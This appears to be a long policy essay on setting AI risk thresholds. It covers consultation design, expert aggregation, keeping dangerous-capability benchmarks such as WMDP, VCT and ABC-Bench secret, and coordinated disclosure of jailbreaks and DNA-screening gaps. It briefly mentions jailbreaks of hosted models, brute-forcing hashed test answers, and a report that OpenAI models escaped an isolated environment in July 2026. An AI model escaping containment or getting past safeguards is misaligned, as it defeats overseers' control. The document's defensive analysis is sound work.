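The OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* invited people to post their thoughts and discuss them with each other, and its text did not ask them to leave out hazardous details. The omission probably did no harm because the questions were general, but a consultation about a particular capability needs more care.

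The form should start with a warning, such as:

> Tell us how much risk you would accept, which harms concern you and who should decide. Please do not describe methods, name targets or point out weak defences. If your argument depends on any of these, write only "I have a restricted point" and your contact details.

The warning should not give examples of what to leave out, since a list of forbidden subjects shows readers where to look. It should also come before the text box, because people rarely read terms and conditions after they have finished writing.

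Someone then has to screen each comment before it appears. This is manageable for a consultation of ordinary size. The US nuclear regulator received 919 comments on its design basis threat, and at ten minutes each, one person could read that many in about four working weeks. If 1% of them contained something hazardous and the screener missed a tenth of those, about one hazardous comment would get through. If a second person independently screened every comment with the same error rate, the chance of any getting through would fall to roughly 9%. Attachments need the same check, including any hidden text or earlier versions stored in the file.

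When screeners find a problem, they should ask the author to rewrite the passage and then publish the new version. Blacking out a few words shows readers exactly where the sensitive information was. If the author refuses or can't be reached, the organisers can publish a summary of the argument.

Screeners, like the custodians of a restricted annex, should be allowed to withhold something only because it is hazardous, and their decisions should be open to appeal. The organisers can publish how many comments the screeners changed or withheld. Screeners should also have no stake in where the threshold is set, which rules out employees of the companies it would bind.

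The private channel is only for people whose point depends on a restricted detail. They should at first give only their name, their field and a general description. A vetted person can then arrange a secure way to receive the rest, or explain that the organisers already know about it. Ordinary email is a bad choice because it leaves copies in too many places. Before the consultation opens, a public body must check whether the law allows it to keep these submissions confidential. If not, an organisation that can keep them confidential should run the channel.

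### Choosing a way to combine views

The number of comments on each side is a poor guide for whoever has to turn them into a decision, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write and a company can ask its staff to write. One person can also use AI to produce thousands of comments that look different from one another.

A survey of a random sample avoids this problem and is fairly cheap. But most people have never had to think about the difference between one chance in 10,000 and one in a million, and small differences in wording may change their answers. It helps to ask for comparisons, such as whether AI companies should have to meet a stricter limit than dam owners.

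A citizens' panel gives people time to think before they recommend a limit. The organisers choose perhaps 50 or 100 people at random, pay them, and let them question experts over several days. Ireland used an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens to discuss its abortion law before the 2018 referendum, so ordinary people can handle a subject on which values conflict sharply. The weak point is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the panel, and someone worried about AI will choose different facts from someone who sells it. Each side could write part of the briefing, without needing restricted material, and comment on the other's part.

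The expert question is better suited to a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The reasons are often the hazardous part, because an expert who explains a high estimate may have to describe a gap in defences. The contributors should therefore be vetted, and only the final estimates should be shared outside the group. The public figure should be a single total, because separate estimates for each route to harm would rank the routes for an attacker.

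Forecasting can also help the organisers find out whose judgement is good, because later events settle the questions forecasters answer. Forecasters could predict when a model will first complete a certain kind of harmless project, and the organisers could use those predictions to decide when to review the threshold. Forecasting works less well for catastrophes, which are too rare for predictions about them to be scored. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The organisers can't wait to see who was right, so they have to decide what to do when informed people continue to disagree.

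### How the choice of average moves the line

Suppose the citizens' panel has chosen the limit above, one extra attack every 10,000 years, which is a yearly chance of 100 in a million. Five experts estimate the extra yearly chance of an attack, also in chances per million, at four levels of capability. These figures are again invented.

| Capability level | Experts' estimates | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
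|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 5, 10, 20, 50, 900 | 20 | 34 | 197 |
| 3 | 10, 40, 80, 200, 3,000 | 80 | 114 | 666 |
| 4 | 50, 200, 400, 1,000, 10,000 | 400 | 525 | 2,330 |

The median, or middle estimate, first passes 100 at level 4. The ordinary mean passes it at level 2, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together) passes it at level 3. So the choice of average, which looks like a technicality, produces three different thresholds from the same experts and the same limit.

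If each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary mean gives the true chance of an attack, which is a strong argument for using it when the harm is severe. But one expert can dominate it. At level 3, the highest estimate contributes 600 of the 666, so the mean depends almost entirely on whether that expert is right. An expert could get a stricter line by exaggerating, but would have much less success getting a looser one. If the person who said 200 said zero instead, the mean would fall only to 626.

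The median resists both kinds of manipulation, but it would stay the same if the highest estimate were a hundred times higher. That is a serious fault if the expert who gave that estimate is the only one who knows about an unguarded route. The sensible response is to ask that expert for reasons in the restricted Delphi exercise and let the others respond. The expert may lower the estimate if the reasons are bad, but if they are good, the others should raise theirs, and the averages will move closer together.

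When a wide gap remains between experts' estimates, the mean is probably better for mass-casualty risks. But how much weight to give a lone, well-argued warning depends partly on how cautious society wants to be, so the citizens' panel should have a say. The organisers should announce the rule for combining estimates before any expert gives one. Otherwise, someone who has seen the estimates could set the threshold by choosing which kind of average to use.

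## Build the tests without publishing their contents

Once the organisers have set a threshold, somebody has to write the test that shows whether a model has crossed it. Test organisers can publish how they write and score their questions while keeping the questions private. Cryptographers take a similar approach. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers of encryption now routinely publish their methods so that outsiders can look for flaws, and keep only the keys secret.

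The analogy has limits. Nobody can work out a random key from a published method, but the method of a dangerous-capability test includes the choice of what to test, and that choice can itself reveal a route to harm. Keys are also easy to replace, while test questions are expensive to write and hazardous ones cannot be taken back after they leak. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, report spending more than $200,000 on 4,157 questions, or about $50 each.

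The organisers also have to decide which parts of the test method to publish. They can safely publish the scoring rules, the number of questions and the question writers' qualifications. They need to judge the list of tested abilities phrase by phrase, as they do with the threshold.

### Proxy tasks

A proxy task is a harmless task that needs much the same skill as a harmful one, so testers can use it instead. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Academics and consultants wrote its questions by looking for knowledge that comes before hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Similarly, a test of croissant-making could avoid mentioning croissants by asking about plain dough, puff pastry or folding.

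Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the test against US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions secret and used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy for them. They tested two models before and after "unlearning", a procedure that removes selected knowledge from a model. On the public biology questions, one model's score fell from 66% to 29% and the other's from 76% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Both models scored about the same on the secret questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

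This is better evidence than a correlation between models, since a stronger model tends to do better on almost any test. But it comes from two small models, and with 122 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The secret questions also came from the same writing process as the proxy questions. The experiment therefore shows that the proxy tracks similar but more sensitive knowledge, which falls short of the ability to build a weapon.

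The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to practical work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped develop it, and that many questions concern problems from their own experiments that a web search would not easily solve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. AI Frontiers calls the test a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology, and reports that OpenAI's o3 model reached the 95th percentile of experts answering questions in their own specialities.

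Yet the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A model may answer an expert's question well, but a novice has to know what to ask and then do the lab work by hand. So the virology test probably measures a model's knowledge much better than it measures what the model enables a novice to do. A threshold for non-expert uplift needs some evidence from both knowledge tests and trials with novices.

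Another approach is to replace the dangerous organism. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests for which outside experts matched dangerous biological agents with low-risk organisms that have similar properties. For one test they chose 15 stand-ins, wrote 60 full laboratory protocols for them, and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions. The protocols alone are fairly ordinary microbiology. The list matching each stand-in to its dangerous agent is much more sensitive, and the report's main text leaves it out.

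### Held-out questions

Held-out items are test questions or tasks that the organisers keep from the public and from developers. They can show whether a model has memorised the public part of a test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a very hard academic test with 2,500 public questions and a private set of the same kind. If a model scored 60% on the public questions but 45% on 500 private ones, it would probably have trained on the public questions, because chance would rarely move the private score by more than about four points.

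Humanity's Last Exam attracted nearly 1,000 expert contributors with $500,000 in prizes and an offer of co-authorship. It banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. The ban is a good rule for an open call because contributors can follow it easily and it doesn't reveal which facts matter. But it also means the exam can't measure a weapons threshold directly.

AILuminate tests how safely a chatbot responds to risky requests. It comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium that lets outsiders contribute through its working groups. On weapons of mass destruction, *AILuminate* (2025) accepts answers that describe them but not answers that enable, encourage or endorse making them. The grader only has to recognise harmful help, so the test needs no list of correct answers and a leak would do less damage. However, a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped.

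METR also uses outside contributors for its tests of autonomous work and has paid them for ideas and finished tasks. The table shows how these projects divided their material.

| Test | Who contributed | What the organisers released | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Academics and technical consultants | 4,157 questions with answers | 122 sensitive biology questions |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 57 virologists | A description and an example question | The rest of the test |
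| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries | 2,500 questions with answers | A private set, and later a second one |
| AILuminate | An open working group | Practice prompts | Prompts for official results |
| METR's task collection | Staff and paid outsiders | Some example tasks | Most of the other tasks |

The WMDP questions no longer separate the strongest models from one another, though a low score can still show that a model lacks the knowledge they test. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87%, compared with 60% for human experts. Li and colleagues warned that models had probably trained on many of the papers on which the biology questions were based.

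The virology test has lasted better, partly because of its format. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it now has 279 questions, each with four to ten statements, and a model scores on a question only if it judges every statement correctly. Random guessing succeeds about once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

One example is usually enough to show outsiders the format. Instead of blacking out parts of a real question, the organisers should write a new one about something harmless:

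> A batch of yoghurt is still thin after twelve hours at the right temperature. Which of these six changes might fix the next batch?

The example should be about as hard as the real questions, or it will mislead people about the test.

### Marker strings and divided writing

Marker strings help to show whether a test has got into a model's training data. The organisers put the same long random string in every test file, so that developers can filter out any document containing it. A tester can also give a model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. The chance of guessing 16 random digits is one in ten million billion, so a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on text containing the marker. A model that fails may still have seen the questions, because somebody may have copied them without the marker. BIG-bench, a large public test, carries a marker,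 but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the test had got into GPT-4's training data.

A public marker is a bad idea for hazardous questions, since anyone could search the internet for it and find leaked copies. The organisers can instead put a different secret marker in each recipient's copy and give developers the markers privately. If a copy leaks with its marker intact, the organisers will know whose copy it was.

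The organisers can also divide the question writing among many people, as they would divide a restricted annex. If 40 people each write 25 questions and see nobody else's, a leak by one of them exposes 2.5% of the test. The writers' instructions also have to be general, because detailed briefs would together list the steps in an attack.

General instructions are much easier to write with stand-in organisms. A few vetted specialists can choose the dangerous work and match it to harmless organisms, while a larger group writes questions about those organisms without learning what they represent. The organisers should still tell the writers that they are contributing to a safety test for weapons risks, since some may not want to take part. The organisers also need someone with full access to check for duplicates and gaps.

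### ABC-Bench

Knowledge questions can't show whether a model can do a job from start to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps. One task is to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. Another is to write code for a robot that handles small amounts of liquid. The third concerns a biosecurity safeguard, and the published paper omits its prompt.

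Eight models attempted each task ten times. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience also spent 175 hours on the tasks, without AI help and with at most five hours per task. They averaged 33% on DNA design, 20% on the robot code and 22% on the third task. The models averaged 70% to 100% on DNA design and 51% to 100% on the robot code.

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, excluding attempts the model refused. Three models refused the third task every time and another refused it in about 90% of attempts, so only four models have usable scores on that task.

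The comparison may also understate what the experts can do. They had to write Python code for DNA design, where many would normally use specialised software, and several made programming mistakes. But their instructions contained more hints than the models' did.

A laboratory check supports the robot results. An OpenAI model wrote code for a real robot while a human assistant relayed any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. So the evidence is good that models can do this kind of work, but weaker on how far they surpass a specialist using familiar tools.

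Proxy tasks also make refusals less of a problem. A test that models recognise as dangerous may mostly measure whether they refuse it. Only one model refused any attempt at the robot task, so testers could measure the ability of almost all the models.

#### A better measure and a worse publication

Liu and colleagues recommend that the tasks in a benchmark match the steps in a pathway to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Their three tasks cover only part of one. But the principle is sound, as a simple example shows. Suppose a project has three steps, all of them necessary. Model A succeeds at each step two-thirds of the time, while model B always succeeds at two steps and never at the third. Both average 67%. If the steps are independent, A completes the project about 30% of the time:

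> 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27 ≈ 30%

B never completes it alone, but B becomes the more dangerous model if a person can do the missing step. An average over unrelated questions would not show any of this.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests and similarly argues that researchers should analyse the whole chain of steps, including access to materials and laboratories, and focus less on biological knowledge alone.

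A scored list of steps has the same drawback as the rated task list that Ackerman and colleagues withheld. Matching tasks to a pathway therefore improves the measure but makes it riskier to publish.

Omitting one prompt only partly solves the problem. The ABC-Bench paper still prints the third task's aim, the agent's tools and the scoring criteria, and suggests further steps to test in an appendix. The paper also shows which models attempted the third task without refusing. Developers need that information, but an attacker could use it to choose a model.

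Liu and colleagues acknowledge the attention hazard but judge that the benefits outweigh it, partly because major AI companies already use the benchmark before releasing models. They also argue that the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature. But they write in their results section that the third task has no published protocol, which, if correct, was a reason to withhold more.

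A safer version could print the two routine tasks in full, without placing them in a pathway. For the third, it could report only that four of the eight models gave usable results and that all four beat the median expert. Developers and vetted researchers could receive the rest. The public would still learn that models match specialists at this work, the finding that matters most for policy.

### Hashed answers

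*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions and hiding only the answers. A hash function turns each correct answer into a fixed-length string of characters, which can be published because nobody can calculate the answer from it. To mark a model's answer, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published string.

Experts hash their answers before sending them in, so even the organiser never sees the answers. The organiser asks the other experts the same questions and keeps only the questions for which enough of their hashes match. The answers have to be short and exact, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter produces a completely different hash.

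That requirement also makes the answers easier to guess. An attacker can hash every plausible answer until one matches. If there are 10,000 plausible answers and each takes a second to hash:

> 10,000 × 1 second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 47 minutes

The attacker needs about half that time on average. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow function that takes one core of a home computer about a minute per guess. The full search would then take a week on one core, but only an hour and 40 minutes on 100 rented cores. A language model can shorten the search further by ranking the most likely answers. If the right one is among the first 100, a single core finds it within an hour and 40 minutes.

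Slowness also costs honest users time. Checking one answer to each of 1,000 questions would take nearly 17 hours on one core.

Bricman replies that the aim is only to make the search unattractive, and that somebody whose model can nearly produce the answer already has part of the knowledge. But a novice could use the hashes to check a model's answers, and that confirmation may help them a lot.

The readable questions are also a hazard because they draw attention to particular topics. Bricman suggests mixing in unimportant questions as false leads, but admits that this makes scores harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while getting all the important ones wrong. Developers can also lie about their results.

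Hashed answers are therefore a poor choice for hazardous biology. Hashes are more useful for showing that the organisers haven't changed a secret test. Before testing begins, they can add a long random number to the complete file, hash it and publish the result, which gives outsiders no feasible way to guess the file's contents. An auditor who later receives the file and the number can confirm that nobody has altered a question.

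### Encrypted databases and secure enclaves

SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, offers better protection against guessing. It scrambles its list of hazardous sequences. To compare an order with the list, the DNA manufacturer has to scramble the order in the same way, which requires secret keys divided among several servers. The manufacturer disguises the order before sending it, so the servers can process it without access to the actual sequence. The manufacturer finds out whether the order matches but can't read the list.

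Unlike with a published hash, nobody can test guesses privately, because every guess has to go through the servers. If the operators allow 100 guesses a day, trying 10,000 would take 100 days and probably attract attention.

An AI test could use similar technology for marking. A developer would submit a model's encrypted answers and receive only the total score. Bricman points out that someone could still change one answer at a time and see whether the total changed, so the operator should allow only a few submissions per model.

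This protects the answers, but the questions still have to be given to the model. If the organisers send them to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. If the developer hands over the model instead, someone could steal it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes giving the model and the questions to a trusted third party, or running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operator should be unable to read. The developer encrypts the model and the organisers encrypt the questions, so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results.

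Enclaves are probably the best option when neither side trusts the other, though both have to trust the chip maker and the software that runs the test. Someone also has to confirm that the developer submitted the same model it plans to release. Agents are harder to test in an enclave because many of their tasks require outside tools or internet access. An enclave that keeps outsiders from seeing the test may still fail to contain a capable agent. OpenAI's models escaped from a different kind of isolated environment in July 2026.

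### Whether anyone can check a secret test

None of these techniques shows that the questions are any good. Peppin and colleagues found that the published studies of AI and biological attacks often gave too little detail about their methods. Anthropic, for example, reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without stating how many people took part or making clear whether the difference was statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies that Peppin and colleagues compared, so a flaw in its approach could have affected most of the evidence without outsiders noticing.

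Humanity's Last Exam shows how people can find errors in a test when they can read the questions. Its reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, so mistakes got through. After publishing the exam, the organisers offered rewards for finding errors. Outside researchers argued that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues then had several experts review a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole.

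Mistakes on that scale could make a threshold useless. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 85%. With the threshold set at 90%, no model would cross it, however dangerous.

Vetted reviewers can look for such mistakes while the questions stay private. They can answer a random sample before seeing the official answers, then discuss any disagreements with the writers. With a sample of 200, a disagreement rate of 15% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal an impossible pass mark. The organisers can publish that rate. A small panel will miss some errors that thousands of readers would catch, so it should include people who doubt the test. The organisers should also pay for each confirmed error.

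Reviewers will find it harder to judge whether the test predicts what people can do with a model. Judging this requires experiments like the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which researchers can use harmless tasks and publish most of their methods.

How long the questions need to stay secret depends on the subject. Tests of autonomous software work are mostly harmless, and organisers hide them only to stop developers from preparing for them and models from learning the answers in advance. They can publish each set of tasks when they replace it, so that outsiders can check the old results. Organisers can usually publish a cyber test based on an unfixed software flaw once users have installed the fix. Some biology questions may never be safe to publish, and organisers will always depend on reviewers who have access to those questions and a reason to find fault with them.

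## Handle dangerous findings that contributors bring

An open process will attract people who have found a real weakness. One contributor may discover that a model gives dangerous help despite its safeguards, and another that a supplier's security checks miss something they should catch. Software security has spent decades working out what such a person should do next. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. In software it normally works like this:

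1. The finder privately sends the software's maintainers, who may be a company or a few volunteers, enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maintainers acknowledge the report, then check whether the flaw is real and how much harm it could do.
3. They write a fix, sometimes with the finder's help, and release it.
4. Users install the fix.
5. The finder publishes the details, often some weeks after the fix. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder publishes anyway.

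When the maintainers don't answer, or a flaw affects many companies, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. It passes the report on, and may also warn trusted experts or operators of critical infrastructure before it tells the public.

### Where the deadlines come from

CERT/CC (2000) announced in October that it would publish flaws 45 days after people reported them, whether or not a fix existed. One critic, Alan Paller, told Government Technology that the wait would help attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also conceded that no policy could have satisfied both sides.

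CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days. The centre can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if fixing it means changing an established standard. It considers 45 days fairly tough for a large organisation. But it doesn't want to wait for a fix before publishing, because finders who see no responsible way to publish often release the details themselves to force the maintainers to act.

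For over a decade, Google's researchers let maintainers choose when a flaw's details became public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding unknown flaws in its own and others' software. The team therefore gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. Under its *90+30 policy*, it publishes the details 30 days after a fix, so a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes then, unless the maintainers promise one within another 14 days. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

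The policy's 2020 version set publication for day 90, even if the fix came earlier. Willis (2021) explains that the 30 days give users time to install the fix. Since July 2025, the team has also announced, within about a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) calls this "an alert, not a blueprint" because it includes no technical details.

### Four premises

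Coordinated disclosure works if someone responsible for the flaw can fix it and the fix reaches the people at risk. It also assumes that attackers may find the flaw anyway, since otherwise silence would be safest. How well these conditions hold varies widely outside ordinary software.

| Where the flaw is | Who is responsible | Can they fix it? | Does the fix spread? | Would attackers find it anyway? |
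|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | The maintainers | Usually | Yes, but often slowly | Often |
| AI model on the developer's servers | The developer | Often only in part | Yes, almost at once | Often |
| AI model that anyone can download | The developer, for new versions | Not in existing copies | Only to people who switch | Often |
| Biological safeguard, such as order screening | Whoever runs it | Often | If every operator adopts it | Probably seldom |
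| The human body | Nobody | No | There is nothing to spread | Hard to tell |

Even in software, a fix can take a long time to reach users. A chip maker's fix, for example, has to pass through phone makers before it protects anyone's phone. Google Project Zero lists its reports on a public page, *Reporting Transparency*, and for most of the fixed flaws there, it doesn't know when the first user's device was protected.

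A hosted AI model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for everyone at once or switch it off. But it is hard to know whether a change has worked. When someone reports a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something it should refuse, the developer may block the reported wording while similar wordings still succeed. Whoever reported the jailbreak should therefore test the model again before anyone calls the flaw fixed.

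Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone can run a copy that the developer can't repair or recall. Users can also remove many safeguards, so an attacker may learn little from a report of a weak one. A finding that the model is more capable than it appeared in tests is more serious, because the remaining defences are all outside the model. The people who run those defences, such as DNA suppliers, need to hear about the finding even though they can't change the model.

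A small calculation shows why it matters whether attackers would find a flaw anyway. Suppose they have a 2% chance each month of discovering and using it on their own. If the maintainers take nine months to fix it, the chance of an attack before then is about 17%. If a deadline gets them to finish in three months, the chance falls to about 6%. Sometimes they will miss the deadline, though, and suppose publishing an unfixed flaw leads to an attack half the time. If they miss 4.5% of deadlines, the overall chance of an attack is:

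> 0.955 × 5.9% + 0.045 × 50% ≈ 8%

The deadline cuts the danger by about half. But if attackers have only a 0.01% chance of finding the flaw each month, the deadline raises the chance of an attack from about 0.09% to 2.3%. Nearly all of that 2.3% comes from publishing flaws that nobody had fixed. These figures are invented, except for the share of missed deadlines, which comes from Project Zero. They suggest that a deadline borrowed from software could do harm in a field where few people are looking for flaws.

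### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes or attacks

Deadlines probably do speed up fixes. By July 2025, only 95 of the 2,131 flaws that Google Project Zero counted had become public without a fix. One software maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as often. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that the Zero Day Initiative, then run by HP, cut its deadline from 180 days to 120 after nine years of data showed makers producing fixes faster. Microsoft objected that faster is not always better.

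These organisations were judging their own policies without a comparison group, and software makers may have had other reasons to improve. Google's team also concedes that some makers put its reports ahead of those with no deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying other fixes. Google itself sometimes misses the team's deadlines. On 3 November 2026, the team's public page listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products.

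The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 software flaws that became known targets of real attacks in the first half of the year. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about such flaws. About 23% of the flaws showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80.

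Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at about −7 days, which means that attacks begin a week before the fix on average. The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. This doesn't contradict Garrity, who counts from publication and uses a median. A mean can be negative even if most attacks come after the fix. Suppose attackers start using one flaw 50 days before its fix and four others 2, 3, 4 and 6 days afterwards:

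> (−50 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6) ÷ 5 = −7

Publication can't have caused the attacks that came before it. It may have helped with some of the later ones, but neither measure shows how many would have happened anyway. Garrity's most useful figure here is the number of flaws that attackers began using within a month of publication. It stayed at about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to the counts for 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. If every published flaw added equally to the danger, early attacks should have risen too. So attackers probably lacked time or skill rather than flaws to use, at least until June. The count may still rise, because some attacks are discovered late.

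Keeping a flaw's details secret after a fix offers limited protection, because attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Google's team therefore treats a public change to source code as roughly equivalent to disclosure.

### When finding outruns fixing

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Flaws usually enter a public catalogue under a CVE number, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 new entries between January and early November 2026. Clubic, a French technology site, put the total above 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. The number of flaws newly known to be under attack is only about 1.4% of the number of new entries, and some of the attacked flaws are years old.

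Fixing software flaws has not become easier as quickly as finding them has. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to keep up with the flaws the model had found.

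Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists many of them in a public ledger. On 2 November the ledger held 5,276 valid findings, after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of these:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
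| Not yet reported | 193 |

By that count, only about 4% are fixed, but the ledger lags behind actual fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws whose maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported, but only about 90 fixes a month since April. At that pace, fixing the rest would take another four years.

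The time people have to check reports limits both those who find flaws and those who must fix them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to check only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 others unchecked to maintainers who had agreed to receive them. By early November, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged 25 of one batch of 34 reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public.

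curl no longer handles reports of these flaws privately, because doing so for so many reports takes more work than the flaws justify. That seems sensible for minor flaws. An AI threshold process could similarly let contributors discuss harmless mistakes openly and reserve its private channel for findings that someone could use to cause harm.

A deadline does little good if most flaws are still unfixed when it passes. In the earlier calculation, the deadline kept a 2% monthly chance of attack from adding up to 17%, and it was worth having because maintainers rarely missed it. With the same invented figures, it does more harm than good once they miss more than about a quarter of their deadlines. Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that there are only a few of them. That argument wouldn't apply to thousands, especially if attackers also had AI to sort through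 them.

Letting deadlines lapse also does harm, because maintainers learn that nothing happens when one passes. In July, Garrity reported that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed the deadline in its disclosure policy without any update to the ledger. Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. By November, Anthropic had marked over 1,600 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck suspects that many sat long enough for someone else to find and fix them.

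The better remedy is to report flaws no faster than people can fix them. If a small team can handle ten serious flaws in 90 days and a finder sends it 100 at once, at least 90 will miss the deadline. The finder can instead send the ten worst with a working fix for each, tell the team how many are waiting, and start the 90-day period for each flaw only when a person has confirmed it. This leaves some flaws unreported for longer, so the finder should reorder the queue whenever there are signs of an attack.

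Verifying findings before reporting them also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for flaws, and his team verifies each one before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He has an interest in making his own service look good, and the method might not work at a hundred times the volume. But a contributor is much more likely to get an answer by sending one confirmed finding than by sending fifty guesses.

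### The Paraphrase Project

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found gaps in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they treated the discovery like a previously unknown software flaw and kept it confidential until there was a fix.

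They took it directly to the heads of two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and brought in the makers of the screening software. The group worked in confidence for ten months on ways to test and repair the software. It waited to publish until the fixes were widely in use, and the paper appeared in Science on 2 October 2025, about two years after the work began. That is about eight times the 90 days that Google's team allows.

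The group also had to decide whom to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, its rule of thumb was to include anyone who had the tools and knowledge to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening tools, said there was no point in putting up a door behind somebody "already in the room". The rule is a good test of how much hazard a disclosure adds, but it doesn't show whether the person can help with the fix or will keep the secret, so an organiser should ask about both.

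The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce the work, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The group had already consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything made public so that other researchers could build on the work, while others wanted to hold more back.

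The solution was tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers based on hazard. Researchers requesting access must state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep it running.

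The endowment solves a common problem. A restricted annex needs someone to answer requests for as long as the material is hazardous, but the original project may run out of money long before then. An organiser without funds for this should plan to release, destroy or transfer the material early.

The updated software still missed a small fraction of the test cases, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) ran a later, harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They found that the repaired or upgraded tools held up well, but that better design tools could eventually defeat them. The data from that study are also available only through IBBIS.

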